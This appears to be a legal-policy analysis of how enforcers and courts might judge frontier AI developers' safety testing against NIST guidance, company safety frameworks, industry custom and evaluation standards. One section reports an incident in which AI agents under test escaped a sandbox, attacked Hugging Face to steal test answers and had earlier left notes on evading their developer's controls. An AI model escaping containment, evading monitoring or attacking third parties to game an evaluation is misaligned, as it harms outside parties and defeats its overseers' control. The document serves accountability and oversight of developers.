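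No published court decision or enforcement action appears to have judged a company's conduct against NIST's AI framework. Fryc writes that courts already rely on documents such as NIST's when they decide how much care a company owed, but the decisions he cites concern industry standards in general. Neither he nor Kierans and colleagues cite a decision that applies the AI framework. Their argument is a reasonable prediction about what a court might do, and a first case would have to be argued largely by analogy.

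### Objections, and what a profile could fix

The framework is voluntary, as developers will point out, but that limits only how much weight a judge gives it and doesn't make it inadmissible. The safety bulletins in *Trimarco v. Klein* were also advisory, and they still helped get the case to a jury.

A much stronger objection is that the framework sets no risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that where no guidelines exist, organisations should "define reasonable risk tolerance". This leaves "reasonable" undefined, so an enforcer cannot use the framework to decide how much risk is reasonable. The problem is central to Measure 2.6, which tests whether the remaining risk exceeds a limit that the developer has set, so a developer with a reckless limit can pass.

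State law fills part of this gap. NIST accepts that legal requirements can influence an organisation's risk tolerance, and the RAISE Act defines how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. But the Act doesn't set how probable such a harm may be before a developer must act, and the parties would dispute that threshold.

The framework's breadth is also a problem, because NIST wrote it for every sector and every use of AI. The same 72 subcategories apply to a bank's credit model and to a frontier model that can write cyberattacks. NIST's remedy is the profile, a version of the framework adapted to one setting. A profile for frontier developers could specify which capabilities to test, which version of the model to test, who should do the testing, and what result should stop a release. An enforcer could use such a profile almost as easily as the CIS Controls.

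NIST has not published a profile of the framework specifically for developers of AI models. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, but that profile will be for infrastructure operators rather than the developers of the models they use. The nearest substitute is the Generative AI Profile. GovAI's *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* pointed out that organisations could not yet carry out some of the draft's suggested actions because the technology wasn't mature, and recommended sorting the actions by maturity. NIST kept them sorted by subcategory. An enforcer therefore has to establish that a suggested action was feasible at the time before faulting anyone for ignoring it.

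*Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), from the private group Secure Controls Framework, matches the profile's entries to numbered controls in the group's own catalogue. The mapping could help an assessor decide what to ask for, but it doesn't establish how much testing is enough and carries no authority from NIST.

The profile covers little catastrophic risk because NIST chose to limit it to risks that had an existing evidence base in 2024, leaving out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. Its twelve risks include help with weapons and cyberattacks, but not a model that evades its developer's control, one of the kinds of catastrophe in the RAISE Act. Its discussion of biology relies on studies that found models gave little more help than a search engine. A developer shouldn't be able to rely on that assessment for a model released in 2026, when models are far more capable.

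The 2023 framework contains one strict sentence on the subject. NIST writes that where "catastrophic risks are present", an organisation should safely stop developing and deploying the system until the risks can be "sufficiently managed". This goes further than Hand's formula because it doesn't weigh the burden of stopping. The sentence would be powerful if read to a jury, but the parties would dispute whether a risk was "present" and what counts as "sufficiently managed", since NIST defines neither term.

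Kierans and colleagues accept that NIST has given frontier developers no clear template for governance and reporting, and they propose several changes. One is for NIST to require developers to record each decision to accept a risk, and their reasons, in writing. Of the proposals, this would probably help an enforcer most, since the record would show what the developer knew and why it went ahead. The paper also proposes that a federal body certify developers that follow the improved framework, with a cap on those developers' liability modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the nuclear industry pays after an accident. The cap would have the same problem as safe harbours, because a certified developer would keep its protection even if the framework had fallen behind what careful developers do.

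### What security enforcers have that AI enforcers lack

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is also loosely worded, and the FTC's staff said there was no such thing as complying with it. Security enforcers can work with it because they also have more exact material. The CIS Controls and NIST's SP 800-53 list specific safeguards, public databases list severity scores for individual flaws, and insurers have years of claims data. When the New York attorney general faulted Filters Fast for leaving a flaw unpatched, NIST had already rated that flaw "critical".

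Enforcers have very little data on how much AI testing reduces risk. NIST describes information security as "a mature field with widely accepted and standardized practices", and the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature. In 2023 it reported that there was no consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk, and it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work. Nobody can yet look up how much a month of red-teaming lowers the chance of serious misuse, so an assessor applying the Sedona Conference's test would have no equivalent of Marsh McLennan's imperfect incident ratios.

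NIST has several projects that could supply more detail, all of them about the security of AI systems:

- A preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile adds AI priorities to version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and defending against attackers who use AI.
- By January 2026, NIST was also preparing "control overlays" for AI systems, which adapt the safeguards in SP 800-53 to a particular kind of technology.
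- In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and ways to reduce the damage. (The draft calls AI "Super Intelligence", so someone searching for NIST's guidance on AI could miss it.)

Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that the Cyber AI Profile could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators and plaintiffs, and KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) says much the same. They may be right, but according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft's outcomes are flexible enough to suit organisations with mature or brand-new programmes, so a weak programme can probably claim to fit them. NIST intends the November draft to give later standards a common vocabulary, so it isn't a list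 of required controls.

The overlays are the most promising of the three, because SP 800-53 consists of specific safeguards that an assessor can check for. Even a good set of overlays would need regular updating. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. On that view, a developer that passed an assessment at release and never reassessed its safeguards would be hard to defend. An order should therefore require repeated tests as well as a fixed list of controls.

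These projects would help most in a case about theft. If someone stole a model's weights, an enforcer could ask who had access to them, whether those people needed a second factor to log in and whether anyone was monitoring the logs, much as New York did with EyeMed. The same controls would be almost no help in judging a developer that kept its weights secure but released a model after poorly testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

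## Holding developers to their own and each other's safety frameworks

NIST leaves the hard decisions about AI testing to developers. The largest developers have since made many of them and published them in frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for, the results that would worry them and how they would respond. California and New York require large developers to follow what they publish, so an enforcer can treat a framework as a promise. An enforcer can also read several developers' frameworks together as evidence of industry custom, and ask why one developer did less than the others.

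### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks, and the firmer one may not be the one that binds it under state law. The older, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets two thresholds for each. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches "High" until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards during development too.

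OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the newer of the two, and the company designates it as its framework under California's SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes three tiers of risk for most of them. The table lists some of the main clauses.

| Framework | Clause | What an investigator can check | What OpenAI decides |
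|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | If a model is Critical, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Dates of the finding, the pause and the new standard | Whether the model is Critical, and what the standard demands |
| Preparedness | If a model is High for cybersecurity, have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Dates of the safeguards and of internal use | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
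| Governance | Estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | Records of any tier decisions | Whether to use the tiers at all |
| Governance | Don't deploy a model if its remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and document why an accepted risk is acceptable | Whether a justification exists and predates the release | What is acceptable |
| Governance | "May solicit" advice from outside experts | Nothing, because the clause promises nothing | Everything |
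| Governance | Protect unreleased model weights with encryption, multifactor authentication and detailed logs | Account settings, logs and encryption records | Little |
| Governance | Reassess the framework at least every 12 months | Date of the last assessment | Whether the framework needs changing |

The clauses on security and paperwork are the easiest to check. An investigator could check compliance with the clause on model weights much as New York checked the security of EyeMed's email account. The clauses on acceptable risk depend on what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and an enforcer can't show that OpenAI broke such a clause just by disagreeing with its judgment. In the framework, OpenAI also describes its approach as "informed by" NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO 42001, but that wording doesn't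 commit the company to any particular part of either.

The promise to halt is much firmer, but read literally, it binds OpenAI only until it has *specified* adequate safeguards, even if it has not built them. A separate passage does require working safeguards during development. The clause became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI released Astra about four weeks later and rated it Critical.

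That release was not necessarily a breach. Unless OpenAI had amended the 2025 text by then, the outcome would depend on whether it kept developing Astra before it had written its Critical standard, which an investigator could establish from dated records. A 2025 forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. The criticism is fair for the clauses on whether safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh for a clause requiring the company to stop work.

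The harder legal question is whether an enforcer can use the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI names only the newer document as its framework under SB 53, and says it will use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The newer document does not expressly promise to halt development. At most it implies such a promise, by allowing development to continue where the remaining risk is acceptable. An enforcer could reply that OpenAI describes the two documents as "together" setting out its practices. Even if that argument failed, a false statement in the Preparedness Framework could still support a charge of deception.

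The two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Governance Framework follows the statute and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore meet all its commitments on severe harm while ignoring a risk that counts as catastrophic under California law.

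Anthropic made a similar distinction in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. With any developer, an enforcer therefore has to establish first which document, and which version of it, the company adopted to meet the statute.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all kept some freedom to adjust their safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

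An enforcer can easily check for the announcement, but the comparison with the rival is much harder to check because it requires evidence about both companies' safeguards. The comparison also sets a low standard. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's blocked 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective. Its main constraint would be its own judgement that overall risk had not meaningfully risen.

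Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the company's general promise to pause alone. Earlier versions had promised a pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place, though the October 2024 version allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without them. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones went ahead.

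The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some of its protections as recommendations to the industry, and says that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. An enforcer who charged Google with failing to adopt one of those protections would first have to show that other developers had adopted it.

These clauses make some sense as policy. If ten developers offer the same dangerous ability without safeguards, an eleventh developer's safeguards protect hardly anyone. But a court applying Judge Hand's test would ask how much harm the safeguard prevents in these circumstances, and would not simply accept the developer's answer. A developer can use an escape clause to rebut a charge that it broke its framework, but the clause doesn't make careless conduct reasonable.

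### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of these promises came in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the nonprofit watchdog The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

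OpenAI answered that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

The dispute is over how to read a table in OpenAI's framework. One column describes the risks of each ability, and another lists the required safeguards. The risk column includes the condition "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention that condition. On the wording alone, the Midas Project has the better argument. OpenAI's best reply is that each safeguard exists to deal with the risk listed beside it,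 so if the risk arises only with long-range autonomy, the safeguard should be required only then.

A judge could rule for or against OpenAI. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the company that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they also tend to give laws that impose penalties a narrow reading, which would help it. The timing of the clarification counts against OpenAI, because it published its interpretation on the day of the release and nobody had a chance to object beforehand.

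Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the parties would have to argue about the facts. The company relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An enforcer would need the test results and the experts' notes to decide whether the company had a sound basis for its conclusion.

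One reason for leniency is that OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High even though, according to its report on the model, it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. If a cautious rating automatically creates legally binding duties, a developer that is unsure has a reason to choose the lower rating. An enforcer could weaken that incentive by penalising only developers that ignored clear evidence or rated a model too low.

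The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty over the release has become public.

### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for its GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. All three came out after the Governance Framework. OpenAI did rate the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no separate rating for loss of control.

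OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations.

The second half of that answer is weak, because a company has to follow any document it designates as its framework under SB 53, whatever else the document explains. But OpenAI has a better defence in the framework's text than the one its spokesperson gave. In the framework, OpenAI promises tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and does not explicitly say that it will publish a tier for every model.

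Other sentences in the same document support the opposite reading. OpenAI writes that when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", and it makes no exception for cases where this is impracticable. It also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it documents the results of its assessments in a report for each model.

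An attorney general could quickly narrow the dispute by subpoenaing the tier reviews of all three models. If OpenAI had reviewed the tiers and kept the results private, the question would be whether its public reports left out something that SB 53 requires, such as a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment. If it had never reviewed them, it would have to explain why doing so was inappropriate or impracticable for its most powerful models. That argument would be especially awkward to make about loss of control, given what had happened in July.

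### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a letter to OpenAI from fifteen attorneys general (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026), the agents carried out more than 17,000 hostile actions to try to steal the test answers. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers (automatic filters) that normally block dangerous hacking.

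The letter accuses OpenAI of running the test "without reasonable controls or oversight", but it doesn't mention NIST or any developer's safety framework. It argues that OpenAI was careless because the company had not confirmed that the environment was isolated and had seen warning signs, including earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected and an agent's notes on how to escape the company's controls. New York's attorney general reasoned similarly about Personal Touch, the home-care company that had ignored written warnings about its security.

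The fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve every policy, procedure and protocol on the safety of its evaluations. Internal rules that never appeared in a published framework could therefore become evidence.

California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

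The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, involved hundreds of agents and was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint calls such assurances misleading and alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

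The caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones, so the state can use it to allege a breach of another statute. It also helps when a promise appears in a blog post or internal policy and SB 53's duty to follow a published framework doesn't apply.

An enforcer might build the broken-promise part of such a case from two statements in the OpenAI Governance Framework. The framework says that OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes (sealed test environments) "with restricted egress by default", meaning the models normally have limited access to outside networks. It also says that "environments are continuously monitored". The sandbox statement helps the enforcer less than it seems to, because OpenAI did have a sandbox and the framework never promised that nothing could break out. The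 monitoring statement is more damaging because, according to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A jury might therefore doubt that anybody was continuously monitoring those agents.

OpenAI could respond that the framework doesn't cover the test. The framework's risk assessments apply to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. But one of the two models tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, from a family that OpenAI had begun to release in June, which weakens that argument.

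Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use an AI system's safety architecture, meaning the protections built into and around it, as a proxy for the developer's care, instead of relying on the developer's promises. In the Hugging Face case, the missing filters, the breakable sandbox and the failed monitoring would all count, whatever the framework said. But a court could learn from the architecture only what OpenAI had built, so it would still need a benchmark for what the company should have built.

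### Why a careful lawyer writes a vague framework

If a law punishes developers for breaking their promises but rarely requires specific promises, developers have an incentive to promise little. Suppose one developer promises to give two outside evaluators four weeks each with every new model, but gives them only three. Another promises to consult outsiders "where appropriate" and consults nobody. The first developer took more care, yet it is the only one that has clearly broken its framework and could face a penalty.

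A developer can also change a commitment it no longer wants to meet. Under SB 53, large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it (Inside Global Tech, 2025). A developer could therefore lower a testing threshold on 1 March, release a model that fails the old threshold on 2 March, and wait until 31 March to publish the change. The law doesn't set a standard for how good the justification must be.

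An investigator should therefore ask for the record of when and how the company approved the change. If the company approved the change after the release, the old promise still applied when the release happened. OpenAI's procedure should leave such a record, because its legal department oversees changes and a board committee receives the material ones. A developer that relied on a secret change while its website still displayed the stricter promise might also have made a misleading statement.

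The usual reply, which is partly right, is that publicity limits how far a company will weaken its framework. The Midas Project built both its complaints largely from documents that OpenAI had published, and journalists, customers and a company's own staff can see when it replaces a number with "where appropriate". But publicity didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. A framework that was vague from the beginning also attracts much less attention, because readers can't easily see when its promises are weakened.

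Minimum standards would work better because they would reduce the advantage of being vague. If every developer had to give outside evaluators four weeks, promising four weeks would no longer expose a developer to a risk that its competitors avoided. New York's S10456 would authorise such minimums, and the industry may not oppose them all. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it argued that the law should be stronger. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who suspects that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. That is a good reason to examine OpenAI's proposals, but a rule that helps an incumbent can still be a sensible minimum.

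In a Carnegie report, Ziosi and others say that one of the first choices California has to make in carrying out SB 53 is how detailed frameworks should be. Others are which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort information about incidents. They expect such choices to shape the state's management of AI risk "for years to come".

Outsiders can check a developer's claims only if its framework is detailed enough for them to tell whether the developer followed it. For each threshold, the framework would need to name the test or type of test, the model version to be tested, who decides, and what action follows. It wouldn't need to include the test questions, since publishing them could help people cheat or misuse the model. A more detailed framework would need more frequent amendments, because a developer that names a test has to change the framework when a better test comes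 along. That seems acceptable if each amendment is dated and explains what replaced the old test.

### Internal rules in a negligence suit

A developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework can violate the RAISE Act or SB 53 even if it took reasonable care. But a negligence plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and New York courts limit how far the plaintiff can rely on the developer's own rules to prove this.

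In *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), a suit over a shop's sale of ammunition, New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself. If the rule demands more than reasonable care, breaking it is not even evidence of negligence. The same court applied this principle in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), after one audience member fell on another while returning to his seat. The opera house's guidelines for its ushers went beyond ordinary care, so failing to follow them did not make it liable.

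The rule protects companies that set themselves higher standards than the law requires. If every ambitious policy became the legal minimum for the company that wrote it, a sensible company would write less ambitious policies. The same incentive makes AI frameworks vague, but the RAISE Act and negligence law deal with it differently. Under the Act, the attorney general can seek a penalty for a broken promise however ambitious it was. In a negligence suit, the court first has to decide whether the promise went beyond what a careful developer would do.

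Take the developer that promised its evaluators four weeks and gave them three. If careful developers generally allow two, the developer promised more than reasonable care requires, and the plaintiff can't use the missing week as evidence of negligence. If they generally allow four, the broken promise can count against the developer, though the jury may still find that three weeks were enough. The developer's own framework is therefore of little use to the plaintiff without outside evidence of what careful developers do.

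The rule in *Sherman* limits the use of a company's stricter internal standard as the measure of care. It matters less when a plaintiff uses internal documents to show what the company knew, because the rule doesn't require a court to ignore that knowledge. A framework that describes how a model might help build a biological weapon is good evidence that the developer foresaw the danger, whatever safeguards the developer promised. New York's attorney general used EyeMed's own practice in a similar way.

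### Do the frameworks add up to a custom?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found many of the same elements in them: thresholds for dangerous abilities, security for model weights, safeguards for released models, conditions for halting deployment or development, a schedule for evaluations, and arrangements for accountability and updates. A developer with none of these would be departing from what looks like common practice.

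The overlap comes partly from copying. OpenAI acknowledges that its Governance Framework draws on METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies. Its Preparedness Framework notes that its reports on abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

Copying makes the common elements weaker evidence of what is wise. Judge Fuchsberg valued custom in *Trimarco v. Klein* because it reflected the experience of many people, and twelve documents that draw on a common source contain fewer than twelve independent judgements. But copying is excellent evidence that a developer knew of the custom, which also matters under *Trimarco*. OpenAI could hardly claim ignorance of practices that it credits to competitors in its footnotes.

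A few firms can establish a custom, since a line of business may contain only a few, but the small number makes the evidence fragile. If four of six developers use a safeguard and one of them abandons it, the share falls from two-thirds to half. The six may also face the same commercial pressure to release quickly, and the escape clauses about rivals make it easier for them to weaken their safeguards together. METR's twelve developers range from Google to the coding start-up Magic, so a defendant could also dispute whether they are in the same business.

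The larger difficulty is that METR recorded which subjects the policies cover, not how well they cover them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) tried to measure quality by scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria draw on risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people, and cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

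The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost every company failed to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, to specify the level of ability at which it would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks. This is compatible with METR's finding that developers write about halting, because a developer can describe halting in general terms without naming the result that would make it halt, which an enforcer needs to know.

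Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best practices already present across the twelve frameworks. This figure is more useful to an enforcer than the ranking, because some developer has already said it can adopt each of those practices. Judge Hand similarly relied in *The T.J. Hooper* on some tugs already having radios. A developer that scores 20% can't easily argue that better practices are unworkable when a competitor has published them.

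The same figure suggests that the whole industry may lag, since even the combined best practices would miss nearly half of the available marks. A developer could reasonably object to a demand for a precise risk limit, because the criteria come from older industries, some with decades of accident data, and nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance that an AI model helps cause a catastrophe. But that doesn't excuse a developer from saying in advance which test result would make it stop.

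The scores have other limits as evidence. They measure documents, so a developer's score can be much better or worse than its actual safety practice. The total also depends on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them. Several companies have since replaced the frameworks that were scored. An enforcer should cite the individual practices, with the name and date of each framework that contains them, and use the percentages only as background.

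Frameworks are also only statements of intent. To prove a custom, an enforcer needs evidence of what developers do, such as test reports, release records and testimony from outside evaluators. In *Trimarco*, a landlord's agent testified to what landlords had installed, and an AI case would need similar witnesses. Developers' published test summaries can supply some of this evidence, though developers choose much of what goes into them.

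### When one developer's precaution binds the others

A single developer sometimes takes a precaution that no framework mentions. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to make the model's weights public. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Moonshot's previous model.

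One company's decision to filter its training data shows that the precaution is technically possible and that a developer can take it and still release a competitive model. This bears on the burden side of Hand's formula, although one company's decision does not establish a custom. The decision also gives later developers notice, so a developer that released a similar model in 2027 would find it hard to say that nobody had thought of filtering.

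It is less clear whether the precaution's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The filtering eliminated 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement over the previous model, or about a sixth. A model that scores 81% may still be able to carry out most of the attacks that worry people, so the reduction in expected harm could be small. The filtering may also make the model less useful to network defenders, who need to understand the same attacks. An enforcer would want evidence of how much real misuse the filtering prevents, which a single test score can't provide.

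The precaution also suits companies that publish their models' weights better than those that keep them private. Users can run a published model on their own computers, where the company can't monitor them, and can remove many of its built-in refusals. Taking dangerous knowledge out before publication is one of the few protections that might still work. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for attackers and close their accounts, so it could plausibly argue that monitoring protects the public at least as well and burdens legitimate users less.

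The expectation should therefore apply first to other developers of open-weight models. It would become much stronger if two or three of them adopted the same filtering and independent tests showed that it reduced successful attacks without making the models much worse at defence. A developer that then skipped filtering would need a reason, such as a different safeguard that worked as well. Until such evidence exists, an enforcer could fairly ask a developer whether it considered filtering and why it decided against it. A developer with no answer would be in a worse position than one with a written analysis that turned out to be wrong.

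## Using evaluation standards and codes of practice to judge AI testing

To fault a developer's tests, an enforcer needs an outside description of good testing. Several bodies have published one, and parts of their guidance are much more exact than NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Some describe how a competent tester works and which records the testing should produce, and an investigator can ask for those records. None specifies how much testing is enough or what result makes a model safe to release.

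The leading documents have very different standing:

- The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, is voluntary guidance on preventing people from misusing powerful models. The institute, then part of NIST, issued a second draft in January 2025, and NIST has apparently never finalised it.
- NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft on 30 January 2026. Comments closed on 31 March, and it still appears to be a draft.
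- The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the law behind it is binding.
- ISO/IEC 42001 is a finished international standard, published in December 2023, on how an organisation manages AI. Independent auditors can certify a company against it.
- STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It has no legal force of its own.

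The table compares what the standards and codes call for. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out what a model can do, for example by rewording a request or giving the model tools. If testers do too little of it, they can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

| Document | Elicitation | Safeguard testing | Independence | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Get the best performance possible, and allow for attackers who could try harder | A well-resourced red team with a set goal | Choose red teams partly for their independence from the developer | Enough detail to reproduce each evaluation; the red team's membership, access and time |
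| AI 800-2 | Optimise performance where the test's purpose calls for it | Little, because it covers benchmarks | Written for developers and outside evaluators alike | Test settings, uncertainty and qualified claims; transcripts as an emerging practice |
| EU code | State of the art, and at least what likely misusers could manage | Check whether attackers could get round the safeguards | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office |
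| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nothing specific | The organisation defines its own tests and criteria | Certification covers the management system, not the test results | Extensive records of policies, risks and checks |
| STREAM | Report the methods used | Report which safeguards were active | No outside tester required | Its whole subject |

### NIST's drafts

The most useful part of AI 800-1 for an American enforcer is its guidance on red-teaming. NIST's Generative AI Profile names attacks to try but doesn't specify how much effort to put into them. AI 800-1, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, recommends that the developer compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a realistic attacker. If the team has less, the developer should compensate, for example by giving the team more access to the model or an easier task.

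Suppose three testers spend 40 hours each trying to make a model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and all fail. The developer's threat profile, which describes who might misuse the model and how, includes a group that could spend 2,000 hours on it. The testers spent 120 hours in total, 6% of that, so their failure is weak evidence that the group would fail too. A developer that released the model without allowing for the difference would have departed from the guidance. An investigator could prove this from records the guidance recommends keeping, which include the testers' goal, expertise, access and time.

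A developer could make the same 120 hours look generous by writing a threat profile about a lone amateur. The institute recommends basing profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinion, so the investigator should ask which of these supports the developer's profile.

Developers may depart from the suggested practices, and the institute suggests that they can document an alternative just as fully, with reasons why it works at least as well. It would be hard to fault a developer that had a sensible alternative and a written rationale for it. If a developer had neither, it would have to invent its reasons after the fact.

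The institute also suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the model may pose in the real world, because attackers keep learning after release. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is worse or the estimate is less certain. The guidance doesn't specify a size, but an enforcer can still ask whether the developer left any margin. A developer that released a model just inside its own limit after a few days of testing would have trouble showing that it did.

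AI 800-1 is weaker evidence because it is a draft. A developer's lawyer would point out that NIST proposed these practices but never adopted them, that President Trump revoked the executive order they were partly written to carry out, and that the draft calls its own approaches "still nascent". But the draft was public, so it can still show that a developer had a chance to learn of the practices. AI 800-1 also covers only deliberate misuse, so it would have been little help in judging OpenAI's agents when they escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do.

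*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2 and gives outside evaluators more specific advice. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The paper advises evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and each change they made to the test and why.

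One of its recommendations is that testers adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from a separate set they haven't looked at. This is particularly easy to check, and the network calls failure to do it one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

Whether the error makes a model look more or less dangerous depends on what the developer is testing. If testers tune their prompts on the same biology questions they report results for, they will probably overstate the model's ability, which errs on the side of caution. The network's document doesn't cover tests of safeguards, but the same error is worse there because it overstates the protection. If a developer adjusts its filter until it blocks 198 of 200 test requests and then reports a 99% success rate, that figure measures how well the filter handles the requests it was tuned on. The filter might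 block only 85% of new ones.

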